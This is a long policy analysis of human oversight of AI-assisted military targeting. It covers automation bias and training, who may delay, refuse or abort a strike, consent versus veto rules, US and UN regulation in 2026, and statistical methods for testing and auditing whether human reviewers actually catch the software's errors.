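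The Army's own board criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The Defense Science Board wanted confusing exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Bode notes that people defer to machines more under the pressure of war, so a crew that can find an error in a quiet classroom may miss it when the radio fails and someone is shouting. Instructors can first teach a check in calm conditions, then add noise, fatigue and shorter deadlines.

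Trainees need to practice refusing the system's recommendations aloud, to the person who wants the attack, and then dealing with what follows. Crews should also rehearse the exact words of their orders, so that nobody accidentally causes a launch by saying "ready".

If half the recommendations in every refusal exercise are false, trainees may learn to reject half of what they see. Hawley and colleagues want operators to avoid both blind faith and wholesale mistrust. Instructors should therefore vary the share of false recommendations, include sound ones that look suspicious, and discuss wrong acceptances and wrong refusals with the trainees immediately afterwards.

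### Evidence from students and the public

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested the effect of showing trainees a machine's failures. In the experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, though they still did not check everything. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the training also led fewer people to follow false advice.

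A little experience with AI may be worse than none. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with somewhat more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. A one-day introduction to the software could therefore leave an officer at the level of experience where people over-rely on AI most. However, the researchers did not control how much experience participants had, so other differences between participants may explain part of the result.

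*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 students and online participants. Each person briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one of them as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

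Participants could not look at the images again, so changing their minds made some sense if they thought the robot had seen more. An officer with live video could look again to settle the disagreement. The result still suggests that making a judgement before seeing the advice, as in the longer workflow for the truck, may not protect that judgement unless people also practise defending it.

None of these three samples consisted of trained targeting staff, and evidence about military crews is much thinner. Hawley's team tried deliberate practice with members of an operational Patriot unit and reported positive results, but his article gives no figures, and the team was evaluating its own course. Units could later buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. The failure exercises therefore have a plausible mechanism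 and some laboratory support, but no published trial shows how many wrongful attacks they would prevent.

### Long quiet periods

Hawley's investigation began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Watching a screen where almost nothing happens takes sustained effort. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, people watching a pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. The longer people go without seeing a threat, the less they expect one. When an alarm comes, they have to work out again who is flying where.

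If this takes 40 seconds, a crew with one minute has 20 seconds left to judge the threat, while a crew with ten minutes has more than nine. A longer decision window makes a slow start less dangerous, but it may also bring hours of watching, as it did before the Kabul strike. The two situations need different training:

| | About one minute to decide | Half an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Following the first label by reflex | Losing attention or settling too early on one explanation |
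| Skill to practise | One or two checks learned by heart | Choosing checks and starting the slow ones first |
| Type of exercise | A sudden alarm after a quiet hour | Evidence that changes halfway through a case |
| Help from the team | Short watches | A fresh reviewer who gives a view before hearing the others' |

The experiments with timers suggested that hurried habits can persist when there is more time. A crew used to long discussions, meanwhile, may be unable to act when a missile is a minute away. Crews who make both urgent and slower decisions need to practise recognising which situation they are in.

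Supervisors could insert simulated targets into quiet shifts to keep people alert. They should do this on a separate console that cannot fire anything, because the false nuclear alarm of 1979 began when test data entered a live warning system.

### What armed forces required in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires training that helps operators and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions. But the directive covers weapons, so it generally does not apply to software such as Maven, which only recommends targets.

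No armed force appears to have published a detailed training standard for AI-assisted targeting staff in 2025 or 2026. Such a standard might specify minimum hours of supervised practice, the software failures reviewers must have encountered, and how often they must work without the aid. Units may have internal courses on this, but outsiders cannot judge them. Officials have said much more about keeping a human in the decision than about training. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hawley had similarly concluded about Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

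## Giving people the authority to wait, refuse and stop

A well-trained officer may spot the pipes and be certain that the truck is harmless, but if only the colonel can refuse a nomination, she can only advise him against the attack. Before the first nomination arrives, her commander has to decide who can delay, refuse or stop an attack, because nobody will have time to argue about it afterwards.

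### Who may approve, delay, refuse and abort

| Power | A possible rule for the truck | What may happen without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The officer if no civilians are near, otherwise the colonel | Each assumes that the other has checked |
| Delay | Anyone in the review, including analysts and the drone crew | People who have doubts but no proof stay silent |
| Refuse | The officer, and only the colonel may reverse her decision | Staff look for another officer who will approve |
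| Abort after launch | Whoever is watching the live picture | The person who sees a child has to find someone with permission to act |
| Let time run out | The nomination lapses | Whoever designed the software has made the choice |

More people should be able to delay an attack than to approve one, because a mistaken delay often wastes only a few minutes. But if ten people can each delay an attack for as long as they like, any one of them can stop every attack. A force could limit each delay to five minutes and require whoever asks for it to say what they are waiting for.

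A refusal also has to bind other reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a wrong nomination. With one reviewer, the nomination has a 20 per cent chance of being approved. If staff can try up to three reviewers until one approves it, the chance rises to 49 per cent. Only new evidence should reopen a case, and the next reviewer should see who refused it and why.

The power to abort is useless if using it takes longer than the missile's flight. The missile aimed at the truck flies for four minutes. If a request to abort passes through three people who take 90 seconds each, the answer comes 30 seconds after the missile hits.

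### Consent and veto over the same ten minutes

Suppose the officer has ten minutes to decide on the truck. At minute four she notices the men lifting the load by hand, and at minute six she asks the drone crew for a closer look, but their answer won't arrive until minute eleven. If the strike requires her consent, the nomination lapses at minute ten and the truck drives away, whatever it was carrying, whereas if she has only a veto, the missile launches while she is still waiting.

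If she had reached a firm view by minute nine, the two rules would have produced the same result. They differ only when she hasn't finished, whether because she is unsure, someone has called her away or her screen has gone dark.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 such nominations are launchers and 100 are harmless trucks. When the officer finishes a review, she catches 75 per cent of the trucks and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the launchers.

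| Reviews finished in time | Rule | Harmless trucks attacked | Launchers attacked | Launchers that get away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Consent | 20 | 684 | 216 |
| 80% | Veto | 40 | 864 | 36 |
| 40% | Consent | 10 | 342 | 558 |
| 40% | Veto | 70 | 882 | 18 |

When the workload rises and a reviewer finishes fewer reviews, more launchers escape under the consent rule. Her commander will quickly notice the escapes and has a reason to send more reviewers. Under the veto rule, the same overload means more launchers are destroyed, so the commander may think things are going well while the force attacks 70 harmless trucks instead of 40.

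With more time for review, a force misses fewer targets by requiring consent. If she could finish 98 per cent of her reviews, the force would miss only 18 launchers under consent that it would have hit under veto. A force that has gained time from better sensors therefore has less reason than before to rely on a veto.

The table assumes that the reviewer is equally careful under the consent and veto rules, but she may not be. If she has a long queue, she can clear it by approving everything, and requiring her consent then protects nobody. A veto rule is also better against a mass missile attack, when a crew has no time to approve each shot.

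American doctrine has begun to consider systems that act without prior human consent. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the joint targeting publication that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The chapter is a forecast, and the Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a human monitoring an action that software has started can at most veto it, so having enough time to do so becomes much more important.

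### When the link fails

A weapon that loses contact in flight can continue to the target that a person approved, circle and try to reconnect, fly to an empty area and crash, or look for a target by itself. The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, from 2012, ruled out the last option for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If they lost communications, they were not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

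That leaves the choice between continuing and turning away. If the weapon always turns away, the enemy can protect a launcher by putting a jammer beside it. But a weapon that always continues will hit the truck even if the officer has seen the pipes and is pressing the abort button. The right default depends on what she might still have learned. For a radar station in the desert that staff checked an hour ago, there is probably little left to learn, and the weapon could continue. Beside a row of houses, it should turn away if there is somewhere safe for it to come down.

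Under a simple veto, a weapon that loses its link continues as if the officer had no objection. Engineers can prevent this by having the weapon continue only while it receives a fresh signal every 30 seconds, which the officer sends by holding down a switch. If she lets go or the enemy jams the link, the weapon turns away. But she can do little else during the flight.

### Decisions that move up the chain of command

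Once headquarters can see the drone's video, a general can make the decision for the officer. The American writer Peter W. Singer called such commanders "tactical generals" in 2009. One four-star general proudly told Singer that he had watched a compound on a live feed for two hours before ordering a strike, and had picked the size of the bomb himself.

The general's involvement may have helped. He could wait for two hours without asking permission, and a senior headquarters usually has lawyers, weapons specialists and intelligence that a junior officer lacks. In Uruzgan, a commander who could see the video might have noticed the children for himself. But a general who spends two hours on one compound has less time for his other duties, and if fifty cases need his approval, most will have to wait.

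On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, a drone followed a convoy that Americans believed was carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the operators had to ask Central Command for permission to attack, and that General Tommy Franks refused after his legal adviser objected. Others have explained the refusal differently. Omar got away. The case shows only that a distant headquarters can hold up an attack that the people nearest to it want to make, whether or not they are right.

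Adding a senior person can weaken the review even when there is plenty of time. If the officer and the colonel work independently and each catches half of the errors, together they catch 75 per cent. If each relaxes because the other will check, and catches only 30 per cent, together they catch 51 per cent, barely more than the 50 per cent that one careful person would catch alone. After a mistake, each can also blame the other.

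Like any added step, the colonel's review has to contribute something, such as the power to divert a drone, and it should happen at the same time as the officer's. If he takes six of her ten minutes, she has too little time left for the judge-first workflow. The orders should also state what happens if he doesn't reply, and if the target is near houses, the attack should not go ahead.

### Blame, careers and legal advice

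If the officer refuses to approve a strike on a truck that is harmless, she will probably never find out that she was right, but if it is a launcher and it fires on a town, everyone will know that she let it go. An approval is easier to defend, because she can say that she followed the software's recommendation and that three analysts and the colonel agreed. Even when a strike kills civilians, the consequences for those involved vary widely. The American military disciplined 16 people after the Kunduz strike but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody after the Kabul strike.

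Paperwork can push people the same way. In September 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for equipment that shoots down or disables drones. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who turns down a request must explain why in writing to a joint task force, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that refusals need a signature and that if an official hasn't answered after 30 days, the person who asked must notify the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November.

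The memo covers permission to field and use equipment, but not the rules for individual shots. Some of it would suit target reviews well, such as giving every hurdle a named owner and a deadline. But if an officer had to write a page to refuse a nomination and only click to approve it, a tired officer would approve it. A force should ask for the same short explanation for either decision, and protect anyone who refuses in good faith from a bad appraisal.

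Legal advisers know enough to object but usually lack the power. Additional Protocol I requires states to make them available to commanders, who still make the decision. An adviser may also depend on the commander she advises for her next promotion. American law is meant to protect her by barring Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent advice military lawyers give commanders.

Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats hold soldiers back with restrictive rules (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). In February 2025 he dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who act as roadblocks. His complaint has some basis, since a lawyer who joins at the last minute can delay a strike long enough for the commander to lose the target. Involving the lawyer while staff are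 still preparing the case would reduce that delay while keeping the advice. Dismissing senior lawyers may teach junior ones that objecting is dangerous, although nobody has published evidence of how their advice has changed.

### The inspector general's review of civilian-harm staff

Officers can refuse with more confidence if a specialist has told them that a building is a school. In 2022, the Pentagon set out to build such expertise with an action plan on civilian harm. Its specialists watched who went in and out of a building, estimated how many civilians were nearby and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

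In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had started to shut down its civilian harm reduction programme, which federal law requires. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), officials had stopped meetings, lost or reassigned staff and halted some funding without formally deciding the programme's future. A year earlier, the department had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm. Al Jazeera, citing The Intercept, reports that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 main objectives, that 133 actions remained unfinished at the end of 2025, and that officials had stopped paying for a platform to record civilian harm.

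Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Pentagon accepted its legal duties, and suggested that some of the disruption came from a reorganisation. Wes Bryant, who used to run the centre's harm assessments, called the report a whitewash that left out a deliberate attempt to close the programme immediately.

The staffing figures come from journalists, not from the inspector general, and they don't match exactly. Fadel and Bowman report that the number of specialists across the department fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine and Central Command's team from ten to one, but a ProPublica reporter told Fadel that Central Command lost its whole team. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose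 and Allam, 2026) first reported that Hegseth had polled his top commanders before the cuts and that all of them opposed reductions, saying the programme helped them do their jobs. By the end of August there was a plan to bring the total back up to about 70, but Hegseth had not signed it.

The Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Such a tool could search old records faster than nine people can. But it can't object to a strike at a meeting, and if it draws on the same database as the targeting software, it may repeat the wrong label.

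### Deciding the limits in advance

If people have too little time or authority at the moment of attack, they might do the hard thinking earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders would record what an autonomous system may do before sending it out. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient uses an advance care directive to record which treatments she would want if she became unable to decide.

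Devitt proposes that commanders first work with the system in training, simulations and trials. The simulation would slow down a system that acts faster than people can follow, so that commanders can examine each decision, and speed up one that spends weeks crossing an ocean, so that they don't lose concentration. Commanders would then write down what they accept and who is responsible for it. The method doesn't set particular legal or ethical limits, and Devitt leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough for it to work.

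Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and want to replace the idea of control, which they argue assumes fairly simple machines and a human who manages every step. They prefer mission command, in which a commander states the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Many Western armies already claim to lead people this way.

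In this arrangement, a human subordinate can recognise when an order no longer fits, which is hard to write into the order itself. A lieutenant who finds a family at the target can see that the colonel would not want the attack, even though nobody mentioned families. Hepworth and colleagues admit that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Until software can recognise such cases, someone has to foresee each one and write it down.

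For the truck, a directive might permit attacks for two hours, in one valley, on vehicles that have just fired a rocket, unless somebody is within 50 metres. The commander can set these terms in advance, including how much risk to civilians she will accept, but she cannot know whether anyone will be within 50 metres at 3.40 p.m. A sensor has to check that at the time, so the directive can be no more reliable than the sensor.

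Facts also go out of date at different rates. If one building in a hundred changes its use each month, about 11 per cent of a target list is wrong after a year and 57 per cent after seven years. A commander could handle that by making every entry expire after three months. But a bus can stop beside the truck within seconds, which is too fast for any expiry date to help.

The comparison with medicine is also limited because the patient takes risks with her own body, whereas the families in the row of houses have not agreed to any risk. Doctors also usually have someone at the bedside who can say that the directive doesn't fit what has happened.

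Advance decisions can therefore replace most judgement at the time of attack if few facts remain unknown and a sensor can measure them reliably, as when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles. Near homes, advance decisions are better used to save time. If the commander has already decided which weapons are acceptable and how long to wait, the officer can spend all ten minutes on what is happening beside the truck.

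### What American rules require

No American rule that is publicly known sets a minimum time for a human decision.

| Document | What it requires or proposes | What it has on time |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons that let people use "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Limits how long an engagement may last, not how short a decision may be |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | An "AI-first" fighting force | Pressure to adopt AI faster |
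| Joint targeting publication (April 2026) | Foresees AI that starts actions while humans monitor | No reported minimum |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Controllable AI and a new version of the directive | No minimum |
| Senate committee's defence bill (June 2026) | Would put the directive's phrase into law | No reported minimum |

The directive also requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use such weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive bans no particular weapon and instead sets requirements, as Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense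 at the time. The word "appropriate" sensibly allows for decisions made in ten seconds or ten days, but it gives an officer who wants another five minutes nothing to cite.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still waiting for the update in July, and there was no public sign of it by late November. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system that lets a person veto its actions could satisfy this definition as easily as one that requires a person's consent before it acts. Trump also ordered agencies to prevent companies from disabling or restricting a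 military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that objects to how commanders use its software therefore could not switch it off on its own, which leaves the power to stop it with the chain of command.

Monitoring may be weak in practice. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

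The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so the bill might apply to software like Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Either change could subject the officer's targeting software to rules that now apply mainly to the missile.

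### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the treaty's group of government experts agreed on 4 September 2026 on elements for a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. By 2025 the group had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its drafts that year would have limited how long and over what area a weapon may operate. Public accounts of the September text mention no minimum time for a person to decide.

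The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports.

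The main positions differ on whether new law is needed:

- **The United States** opposed binding rules at the conference. It has long argued that the law of war already covers these weapons and that better technology can reduce civilian deaths.
- **Russia** also opposed them, and holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how its people control such weapons. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent tighter limits.
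- **Turkey**, which makes and exports armed drones, has not joined the call for a treaty. It abstained in 2023, when the UN General Assembly first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons.
- **The ICRC** wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. It called the conference a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October.
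- **Campaigners and more than 100 states** want a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a new protocol within a year and accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress.

The opponents reasonably argue that existing law applies and that the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. No single number of minutes would suit both a ship under attack and a house in a quiet street. Supporters can reply that a general duty with no agreed limits leaves each army to judge its own practice, and that a ban on weapons that target people would not require agreement on a number of minutes.

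Even a strict protocol might do little to protect the people beside the truck, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. The software that sends the officer a nomination is decision support, even if she approves the nomination after 20 seconds, so the new rules probably wouldn't cover it.

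## Testing whether the control is real

If the officer approves a nomination after 20 seconds, her commander can't tell from the approval alone whether she checked it. To find out whether she checks, someone has to send her nominations they know to be wrong and count how many she stops.

### A trial before the system enters service

A seeded error is a known mistake that an evaluator places in an exercise. In one possible trial, ten crews each review 40 recorded cases, 20 with three minutes per case and 20 with thirty. Three cases in each set of 20 contain a seeded error, and the software's advice is right in the other 17. Across all ten crews, this gives 30 cases with seeded errors and 170 with correct advice at each time limit. Each crew needs up to 11 hours.

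Half the crews should start with the short window and half with the long one, because habits formed under time pressure can persist. Each case should appear in both windows, since the long window might otherwise look better only because it had easier cases. No crew should see the same case twice.

The errors should be of several kinds, such as pipes that look like launch tubes, a barracks that has become a school, or a family that arrives after the software's image was taken. The crew must be able to discover each one. A few should require a drone check or a phone call that takes 15 minutes or more, so that the crew could catch them only with the longer window.

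The evaluator records the catch rate, the share of sound nominations that crews wrongly refuse, the time they spend and the evidence they open. Average reliance on AI advice and crews' own opinions are easier to collect but less useful. In the pathology experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, but that average combines good advice with bad. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for checking an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

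After each case, the evaluator can also ask the officer why the software recommended the target and what errors the software tends to make. Khyati Singh calls this the comprehension test in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), and thinks an operator who cannot explain the recommendation cannot validate the target.

Suppose the trial produces these invented results:

| | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
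|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Sound nominations refused | 9 of 170 | 10 of 170 |
| Typical time spent | 2 min 40 s | 14 min |
| Cases in which the crew opened the evidence of the error | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The longer window clearly helped. Crews caught many more errors because they opened the evidence, and they refused hardly any more launchers. They used only about half of the 30 minutes, so the evaluator might try 15 minutes next.

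### How many errors a trial needs

Catching 27 of 30 errors is a catch rate of 90 per cent, but with so few errors the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 98 per cent. The crews might miss one error in four in the long run. With the short window, they caught 15 of 30 errors, which gives an interval of 31 to 69 per cent. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

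To show with 95 per cent confidence that the catch rate is above 90 per cent, the crews have to catch 29 errors out of 29. If their true rate were exactly 90 per cent, they would do this with probability

*0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7 per cent*

An operator who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 5.2 per cent chance of catching all 28 in a trial, which is just above the 5 per cent limit. Showing a catch rate above 90 per cent therefore takes 29 errors with no misses, or 46 if the evaluator allows one miss. Showing a rate above 99 per cent takes 299 errors with no misses.

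Good crews often fail such a strict test. A crew with a true catch rate of 95 per cent would catch all 29 errors only 23 per cent of the time. A crew that misses one error in 29 may therefore still have a true rate above 90 per cent, even though the trial hasn't established it. Smaller gains from extra time also take larger trials to detect. An evaluator needs about 80 errors in each window to reliably detect a rise from 60 to 80 per cent.

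These calculations treat every error as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates the strength of the evidence when one crew reviews several errors. The 27 catches might come from nine crews that caught every error and one that caught none. The average would look excellent even though the tenth crew was dangerous, so the evaluator should report each crew's result as well as the total.

The trial can also supply a number missing from official requirements. Boardman and McNeish reproduce draft requirements from a NATO research group, under which a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project is meant to replace the bracketed words with a measurable figure. A project could run the trial with several time windows and enter the shortest one in which its crews reach the catch rate it needs.

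### When the longer window doesn't help

If crews catch 29 of 30 errors in three minutes, they don't need thirty minutes. But if they catch about half whether they have three minutes or thirty, the extra time isn't giving them more control over those errors, and the commander shouldn't present it as a safeguard.

If a longer window doesn't help the crew catch errors, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests where to look for the cause. Error detection depends on whether people can detect the errors at all, whether this crew can, and whether the crew has an effective way to intervene. A record of what evidence the crew opened helps to separate the three. If they had no access to the 2019 note about a school, the database needs repair. If they could have opened the video of the yard and didn't, the fault may lie with the screen, their training or their habits.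 If they saw the children and still approved the attack, the evaluator should ask whether they were afraid to contradict someone. After fixing the cause, the evaluator has to run the trial again, because the longer window may start to help only then.

The catch rate can also rise for a bad reason. Suppose that with more time, crews catch 70 per cent of the errors instead of 50, but refuse 25 per cent of sound nominations instead of 5. They may simply have become more suspicious of everything. Psychologists separate ability from suspicion with a measure called detection sensitivity, or *d′*:

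*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of sound nominations refused)*

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. In this example *d′* falls from about 1.6 to 1.2, which means the crews have become worse at telling harmless trucks from launchers, even though they stop more attacks on harmless trucks. A commander might still accept that trade-off beside a row of houses, but could get the same effect by telling hurried crews to refuse more often.

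### How much of the decision belongs to the human

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something other than mistakes. They ask how much of a person's behaviour the machine's output leaves unexplained. If anyone who sees the software's label can predict what the officer will do, she adds nothing of her own. For a machine that sorts objects into two classes, the formula is:

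*human responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)*

*Y* is the machine's classification and *X* is the person's action. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the classification is known, and *H(X,Y)* is the uncertainty about both together.

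Suppose the software labels 50 of 100 trucks as launchers and 50 as harmless. The officer attacks 45 of the first group and five of the second. She attacks half the trucks, so *H(X)*, the uncertainty about her action, is 1 bit. Someone who knows the label can predict her action nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her responsibility is the second figure divided by the first, or 47 per cent. It would be zero if she followed every label and 100 per cent if she attacked half of each group.

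An officer who ignored the label and tossed a coin would also score 100 per cent, so the score measures influence, not good judgement. An evaluator has to read it alongside the catch rate.

The formula can also mislead when applied to targeting logs. If the log contains only nominations, the software's label is always "launcher", so *Y* never varies and the formula gives 100 per cent even for an officer who refuses only one nomination in a thousand. The evaluator must include trucks that the software passed over, or use the full version of the model, which also accounts for the machine's measurements and analysis.

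Douer and Meyer analysed a weapon that classifies objects while an operator makes the final decision. When the machine's *d′* was more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility fell below 20 per cent, even though the operator could overrule every classification. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Responsibility was higher when the operator and the designers weighed the possible mistakes very differently. For example, an officer who minds hitting a harmless truck far more than the designers did would sensibly rely less on their software.

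Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, then tested the model on 60 students. Each student played a factory inspector who sorted defective items from intact ones by the length of a rectangle, aided by a red or green signal from a classification system. They made the task easy for some students and hard for others, and every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

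| Students' accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 69% | 77% |
| Lower | Higher | 12% | 46% |
| Higher | Lower | 87% | 85% |
| Higher | Higher | 47% | 60% |

A second experiment, with 30 students all doing the hard task, added two more conditions. Across all six conditions, predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.98. The model therefore ranks the conditions well, but its predicted values can be far from the measured ones. Students who were bad at the task and had a good system took almost four times the predicted share because they overestimated their own ability. They also did worse than the system would have done alone. A higher human share is not a goal in itself, because a commander who set a minimum of 40 per cent might get more interference and more mistakes.

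The weapons model assumes a rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. It also assumes that neither the operator's abilities nor the machine's change, so it doesn't fit an officer who is tiring in the eleventh hour of her shift. The model leaves out time, so it can give the same result for consent and veto, even though an attack is called off under consent and goes ahead under veto if the officer doesn't respond in time. An evaluator can measure responsibility separately in short and long decision windows, but the model doesn't predict how the two measurements will differ.

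### Auditing real operations

Once the system is in use, the unit can keep records of how people respond to it. The American standards agency NIST recommends statistics on how often people override an AI system, together with reported errors and escalations, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*. For targeting, each figure could have a reassuring explanation or a worrying one:

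| In the log | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | Staff had studied the target earlier | Nobody looked | Compare easy cases with hard ones |
| Few refusals | The advice is good | The review is empty | Seed errors and recheck approvals |
| Few delays | The evidence arrives in time | People are afraid to ask | Question staff in confidence |
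| No aborts | Nothing changed after launch | The order arrives too late | Rehearse an abort and time it |
| Few errors discovered later | There were few errors | Nobody investigated | Investigate a random sample of strikes |

Review times are most useful when the auditor compares them across cases. If the officer spends 40 seconds on a radar station in an empty desert and 40 seconds on an inhabited house, she is probably following a routine.

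The refusal rate is the easiest figure to misread. In this invented example, two units each review 1,000 nominations and refuse ten:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong nominations refused | 9 | 5 |
| Sound nominations refused | 1 | 5 |
| **Refusal rate** | **1%** | **1%** |
| Wrong nominations approved | 1 | 45 |
| **Catch rate** | **90%** | **10%** |

A low refusal rate doesn't establish that reviewers are careful. A unit with good software and careful reviewers can have the same number of refusals as one with worse software and reviewers who catch almost nothing. A high rate is ambiguous too, since the advice may be poor or the reviewers too suspicious.

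The auditor can tell the units apart by rechecking approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the human agreed with the machine, and asking people to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. If an auditor rechecks 299 random approvals and finds no mistakes, the unit can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its approvals were wrong. A sample of that size from Unit B would contain about 14 mistakes. The auditor needs better evidence than the reviewers had, such as newer images, or the auditor will repeat their mistakes. For fixed sites, the recheck can take place before the attack, early enough to save lives.

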